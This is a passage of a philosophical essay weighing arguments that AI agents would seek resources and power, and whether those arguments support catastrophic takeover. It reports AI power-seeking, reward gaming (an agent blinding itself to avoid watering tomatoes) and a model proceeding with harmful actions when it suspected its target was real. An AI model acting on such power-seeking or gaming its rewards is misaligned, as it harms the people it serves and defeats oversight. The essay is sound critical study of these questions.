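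This is a sensible place to draw the line, but the prediction then depends on whether any agent could get so far ahead of the rest, which his theorems don't address. In a world of many powers, most gains in resources leave an agent far from controlling the outcome, and they provoke the rivalry and bargaining that Fearon and Tullock describe. In that case, we have to know what the agent wants and what it would lose by acquiring the resources.

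Power in Tarsney's sense also differs from owning resources. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that each would accept any topping another suggested. Each of them has absolute power over the pizza without having acquired anything. Once people want different things and stop deferring, one person's power limits another's.

### Whether intelligence makes acquisition cheap

Gallow argued, in reply to people who expect a superintelligence to have low costs, that a cost is whatever the agent doesn't want. This definition is hard to apply to energy costs, which are much the same for many goals.

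Suppose one design for a machine takes 100 megajoules to build and a cleverer design takes 10. An agent that uses the cleverer design gets the same machine with 90 megajoules left over. If it cares only about results and can ignore the surplus without loss, it can't be worse off, whatever results it wants. So, without knowing what the agent wants, we can say that ability reduces the energy it needs to build the machine.

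Anyone who believes that energy helps with nearly every goal has to accept that using it up hinders nearly every goal. They can then reasonably expect a more efficient agent to use up less of it. Gallow could answer that a random agent in a grand-world decision is as likely to enjoy wasting energy as to dislike it. But such an agent is also as likely to dislike having energy as to want it, so energy wouldn't be generally useful in the first place.

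Time is more complicated, because greater ability also improves what an agent could do instead. The agent that checks insurance cases took 20 days to get a server that added 10 cases a day, and its break-even probability was 25%. Suppose it becomes ten times as fast at everything. It now checks 100 cases a day and needs two days to get the server, so a failed attempt still loses it 200 cases. If the server still adds 10 cases a day, it adds 980 over the remaining 98 days. The break-even probability is then about 20%, so becoming ten times as fast hardly changes the decision.

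If the server instead doubles the agent's output, it adds 100 cases a day, or 9,800 over the remaining days, and the break-even probability falls to about 2%. A more able agent therefore has much more reason to acquire a resource that multiplies what it can do, as extra computing power might if the agent can run more copies of itself. A resource that adds a fixed amount becomes relatively less important as the agent improves.

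The extra ability is also worth less against rivals who have it too. In Tullock's contest, two equal rivals each spend a quarter of the prize's value. If each unit of effort becomes ten times as effective for both, their chances stay the same and each still spends a quarter. Greater intelligence can reduce the resources needed to collect sunlight or mine an asteroid, but not those needed to win a prize from someone who has become just as intelligent.

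## Restating the weak thesis with costs included

The weak thesis compares an agent that has extra resources with the same agent without them, and leaves out what the agent would have to give up to get them. We can add this to the thesis in several ways. Some of the resulting claims are true almost regardless of what agents are like, while others could easily be false, so it matters which one a writer has argued for.

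### Two tests of content

We can test a claim by asking whether coherent agents, meaning agents that maximise expected utility, could make it false in some possible environment. We can also ask whether it rules out any behaviour we might observe. "People choose whatever they most prefer" fails both tests if we infer people's preferences only from their choices. "Most people in this town take the bus to work" passes both, because a count at the bus stops could show that most people don't.

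A single odd agent can't refute a claim about most goals. To show that such a claim could be false, we have to imagine a population of coherent agents for which it fails. Gallow proves that when two acts have different expected consequences, infinitely many possible desires favour one and infinitely many favour the other. He adds that this doesn't count against the instrumental convergence thesis, which is about what agents are *likely* to do.

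### Four claims about net usefulness

When we count every cost, including risk and the best alternative, the weak thesis could mean any of four things:

1. *The truism*: resources are worth acquiring whenever the benefits exceed the costs.
2. *The some-price claim*: for almost any goal, there is some price above zero that is worth paying for more resources.
3. *The worth-the-cost claim*: for most goals, in many realistic situations, some available acquisition is worth its full cost.
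4. *The seizure claim*: for most goals, worthwhile acquisition extends to taking what others hold or disempowering them.

The truism fails both tests, as a chess example from Arbital shows. A strong chess program usually protects its pawns, but it will sacrifice one whenever that gives it a better chance of checkmate. The statement that it protects a pawn whenever protecting it is worthwhile would be equally true of a program that never lost a pawn and one that gave all eight away. Similarly, the truism fits both an agent that hoards everything and an agent that acquires nothing. We still have to calculate whether acquiring more is worth the cost, and we can't predict the result from the truism.

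The some-price claim is almost a tautology, but it could be false. It follows from the earlier argument that an agent will accept a small enough risk to reach a position it strictly prefers, but only if the resources would make the agent strictly better off. A tea drinker who is sure of getting tea would pay nothing for a coffee voucher. If most agents saw most resources that way, the claim would be false.

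The restated thesis rules out hardly any behaviour, because we could refute it only by seeing agents turn down resources they could have for almost nothing. Suppose a million agents would each give up at most one second of work for an extra server, and the shortest application form takes a minute. None of them will apply, even though they all fit the thesis by being willing to give up something for the server.

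Whether the worth-the-cost claim is true depends on how far real environments differ from an island where every tool takes more work to make than it saves. On such an island, coherent agents would make no tools, whatever their goals. The claim would be false if we observed that capable agents with varied goals generally do best by acquiring nothing.

The seizure claim is much stronger. In its most extreme form, it is what Thorstad calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that there are several things that a wide range of intelligent agents would likely pursue so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. An agent that buys a server every week for a century would not support this claim.

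### "Other things equal"

Carlsmith (2021) writes in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that an agent pursuing problematic objectives will generally have "incentives, other things equal, to gain and maintain forms of power". This describes gross usefulness, because if other things are equal, the agent gains power without losing any time, running any risk or giving up an alternative. The agent that checks insurance cases, for example, would have its second server and still have all 100 days left.

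We could also read the phrase more loosely, to mean that the agent has some reason to seek power, though other considerations may outweigh it. The agent would then seek power if the drawbacks were small enough, which is roughly the some-price claim. We can't tell from either reading whether the agent will apply for a server when the application takes 20 days.

The phrase "other things equal" therefore makes it easy to weaken a claim without noticing. A writer might begin by saying that most agents will find some acquisition worth its cost, then add "other things equal" when asked about agents that acquire nothing. Those agents can no longer count against the claim, because in every case something wasn't equal, either because the price was too high or because the agent had something better to do. The added phrase has replaced the worth-the-cost claim with the some-price claim, even though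 the rest of the sentence is unchanged.

Carlsmith says that instrumental convergence is an empirical claim, not a conceptual one, and he describes a possible exception. A system that runs an electrical grid might wrongly want to send electricity to only one of two towns, but still give a very low score to any plan that involved seeking power in ways its designers didn't intend.

He also discusses costs directly, in reply to the objection that most people don't seem very interested in power. He writes that it makes little sense for most people to devote themselves to starting a billion-dollar company, but that most would walk across the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque.

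The cheque example supports only the some-price claim, since crossing a street takes very little effort and hardly anyone finds a cheque like that. To support the worth-the-cost claim, we need to know how many such cheques there are, how large they are and how much effort it takes to reach them. A paid job offers much less money for much more effort, and most adults still take one.

### Most goals and most situations

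Carlsmith's formal definition also leaves open how often agents will seek power. He counts a system as fully aligned with respect to power-seeking only if no physically possible input would lead it to seek power in unintended ways because of its objectives. His thesis is that systems that plan strategically in pursuit of problematic objectives will, by default, fall short of this standard. One possible input is enough for a system to fall short, even if the system never receives it, so strictly the thesis is that most such systems would seek power in *some* situation. He defines a separate standard for the inputs a system will actually receive, and says this is ultimately the one we care about.

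"Every agent has a situation in which acquisition is worthwhile" is a different claim from "there is a situation in which acquisition is worthwhile for every agent". Suppose ten collectors each want stamps from a different country, and ten shops each sell stamps from a different one of those countries. Every collector can find a shop where it is worth buying something, but nine of the ten would buy nothing in each shop. If another shop sold £10 notes for £5, all ten would buy there. Someone who knows which shop a collector has entered, but not what the collector wants, can predict a purchase only in the shop with the banknotes.

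The order of the quantifiers matters even when both are "most". The table shows which of three offers each of three agents would find worth accepting.

| | A cheap loan | A spare server | A plot of land |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmer | Yes | No | Yes |
| Agent checking insurance cases | Yes | Yes | No |
| Agent fetching milk | No | No | No |

Two of the three agents should each accept two of the three offers, so for most of these agents, acquisition is worthwhile in most situations. But the loan is the only offer that most of the agents should accept. An observer who knew which offer an agent had received, but not the agent's goal, should expect it to decline either of the other two.

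Gallow takes the observer's point of view by fixing the decision and varying the desires. His examples therefore count against the claim that most goals favour acquisition in *every* situation. To refute Bostrom's claim about a wide range of situations, we would need to know how common such examples are among the decisions agents actually face. Gallow assigns no probabilities to decisions, so this question remains open for both him and his opponents.

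Arbital comes closest to stating the worth-the-cost claim exactly. The article proposes taking all computer programs between 20 and 1,000 bits long that could serve as workable utility functions. A strategy counts as convergent if it seems to be part of the best available plan for at least 90% of them, given what we believe about our universe. Because the claim is about best plans, it already accounts for costs and alternatives. It covers only the conditions we think most probable.

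Nobody has carried out the count, and the article relies on an intuitive judgement of how it would turn out. Choosing short programs is also just one of many ways to draw goals at random, and the bicycle example showed that the choice of method can change the answer a great deal. Nor does the article hold entirely to this claim. Its closing list of unfinished work includes a reminder to explain that the thesis is about "convergent pressure, not convergent decision", and a pressure that other considerations can outweigh is closer to the some-price claim.

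### Evidence from ordinary acquisitions

Everyday examples give the best support for the worth-the-cost claim. A monastery and a football club want very different things, but both buy electricity. People with all sorts of goals take jobs, buy tools and save money. Investments that return more than they use are worthwhile for nearly anyone who can wait for the return. The claim requires only that *some* available acquisition is worth its cost, so an agent with a thousand bad opportunities and one good one still supports it.

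Ordinary buying and selling shows that agents gain by exchanging resources, but not that they gain by accumulating them. When the football club buys electricity, it ends up with more electricity and less money. A pensioner who is spending their savings may make a worthwhile purchase every day and still get steadily poorer. Wages and investments are better evidence that accumulating helps, though people earn wages by giving up time.

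The evidence also comes mostly from humans and their organisations, which are not a random sample of possible agents. Carlsmith considers the objection that people seek power only because evolution selected for it. He replies that the argument for instrumental convergence starts from the usefulness of power, not from human behaviour. That reply is fair, but it means that what people buy is weak evidence about most possible goals.

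Carlsmith describes an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of artificial agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps. The trainers rewarded the agents only for hiding or for finding the hiders, yet both teams learned to take control of the objects, despite their opposite goals. The hiders even locked away ramps they had no direct use for, so that the seekers couldn't climb over their walls. But as he says, the researchers seem to have designed this world to see whether agents would learn to use tools. They put useful objects within easy reach, so the experiment can't show how often agents elsewhere would find such objects worth the effort of acquiring.

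We also can't conclude that something was worth its cost as a means just because an agent acquired it. Thorstad mentions an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. It learned to pursue keys as an end in themselves, and where keys were plentiful, it kept collecting them and ignored the chests. Anyone counting keys would have recorded a clear case of resource-seeking, but these keys didn't serve the researchers' goal of opening chests.

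### What would count against the worth-the-cost claim

A fair test would measure how acquiring resources affects agents' goals, as well as what agents choose. Researchers could give capable agents a wide variety of long tasks, offer them extra computing power at realistic prices, and make a random half accept and the other half refuse. If the agents that accepted usually achieved less, this would be evidence against the claim. Random assignment matters because an agent might turn down a good offer out of ignorance or because its training discouraged accepting. In the original server example, applying would be worthwhile on average even if every agent would have declined to apply.

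Surveys of real opportunities could also count against the claim, for example by showing that the chance of success usually falls below the break-even probability, or that organisations free to expand generally serve their purposes better by staying the same size. We might also find that most of the agents people build have small tasks. Arbital accepts that an agent with a penalty for affecting the world, and a goal it can satisfy with limited effort in a limited region, would take only the minimum it needed. If most real agents were like this, the claim might be true of most possible goals but still be a poor guide to real agents.

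A person's refusal to rob a bank is not evidence against the worth-the-cost claim, because that person may still earn a salary. An agent's refusal to buy one overpriced server is not evidence against it either. But defenders of the claim should say in advance which situations count as realistic. Otherwise they can dismiss each counterexample as a special case, and the claim becomes as hard to refute as one qualified by "other things equal".

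### From buying to taking

Some of the best-known statements of the thesis go almost directly from the gross usefulness of resources to the claim that agents will seize them. In his 2008 talk, Omohundro moves from the usefulness of resources to not caring "who you hurt" in a single sentence, without considering what the harm might cost the agent.

Omohundro's position in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) is harder to place. He says the drives will appear in advanced systems of any design "unless explicitly counteracted". If a drive counts as counteracted whenever resources aren't worth acquiring, this is close to the truism, since an agent will seek resources except when something makes them not worth seeking. If only deliberate design counts, he is making at least the worth-the-cost claim about nearly every system. The second reading fits better with his conclusion that designers must take great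 care to prevent harmful behaviour.

Bostrom's definition, which covers a wide range of goals and situations, is a version of the worth-the-cost claim if we include his later remarks about costs. Those remarks narrow it considerably, but his conclusion is much stronger than the narrowed claim. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which Gallow quotes, he writes that we can begin to see the outlines of an argument for fearing that existential catastrophe is the "default outcome" of creating machine superintelligence. Such an argument depends on something like the seizure claim. Gallow observes that Bostrom never sets the argument out explicitly and hedges most of what he says about it.

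Thorstad accepts that most people sometimes pursue money and other kinds of power. He writes that far fewer do so in ways that greatly harm others, and that hardly anyone seeks control over all of humanity, partly because most people find the prospect unappealing. He can therefore accept the worth-the-cost claim and still reject the seizure claim.

Thorstad examines one argument meant to take us from one to the other. The argument is that people will soon deploy many misaligned agents, and that misaligned agents would pursue some things far enough to disempower humanity. He replies that misalignment can be trivial. A system that valued people drinking green tea slightly more than it should would be misaligned, but we would have no reason to expect it to overthrow anyone. The known training failures are also small. One agent, rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see, put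 a bucket over its head and stopped watering them.

Thorstad also asked GPT-4o, a model now long out of date, about Russell's example of the rushed cancer cure. The model answered that it would not give everyone tumours, and Thorstad takes this as a sign that advanced systems will understand instructions too well to make that mistake.

The answer is weak evidence about what such a system would do. Carlsmith had already argued that the main difficulty is getting a system to *want* what people want, not to understand them. He suggests that agents trained to get bananas might come to understand human wishes very well, and act on them while people rewarded them with bananas, but still care only about bananas. Anthropic's later replays with Claude Mythos 5 also suggest that understanding isn't enough, since the model went ahead about as often when it recognised that its target might be real.

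Still, the banana example doesn't establish the seizure claim either, because we can't tell from the agent's goal whether it would get more bananas by force than by working for them.

### What the arguments establish

Defenders can reasonably reply that they did discuss the costs critics accuse them of ignoring. Bostrom's qualifications, Arbital's comparison with the best alternative and Carlsmith's cheque all suggest that they at least sometimes meant that acquiring more resources is worth the cost. They can add that low-cost opportunities are common, such as using a bank account or an electricity supply.

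They can also say that the danger could be serious even if the seizure claim is false for most goals. Even if most possible agents would leave us alone, the agents people actually build might not. Carlsmith's argument needs only some deployed systems to seek power on a large scale, which he illustrates as causing more than a trillion dollars of damage altogether. He treats the claim that this would go on to disempower humanity as a separate premise with its own probability. In 2021 he put the chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later at more than 10%. Tarsney remarks that even a 50/50 chance that the first superintelligent agent would tend to seek power would be more than enough to worry about.

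The critics' best reply is that the general arguments establish much less than the conclusions people draw from them. Tarsney's theorems are a good example. He criticises earlier theorems for relying on particular environments, such as a universe divided into regions, when the thesis is about a wide range of situations. His own results are far more general, but they support only the some-price claim about what an agent would give up for power. He acknowledges that an argument from a default tendency to seek power to a catastrophe must also show that developers can't be very confident of having removed the tendency before they release a system, and that a superhuman agent with that tendency would be catastrophic, and he doesn't try to prove either.

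Gallow and Thorstad both conclude that abstract reasoning about unknown goals won't settle the matter. Gallow wants empirical work on what future AI systems are likely to desire, and Thorstad wants explicit assumptions about how they learn and what they experience in training. They are right about the seizure claim. For the worth-the-cost claim, we most need to know how much useful things cost where agents will operate, and we already know a good deal about that.

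The modest form of the worth-the-cost claim, which requires only one worthwhile purchase, is probably true. But it gives little support to the seizure claim, because the acquisitions that make it plausible cost little largely thanks to other people's cooperation. A shop sells the agent a server, a power company runs the cable, and the police don't object. An agent that takes a server by force loses that help and may face active resistance. This might matter very little to an agent strong enough to do without the help and overcome the resistance, but ordinary purchases, such as people buying electricity, don't show that any agent is that strong.
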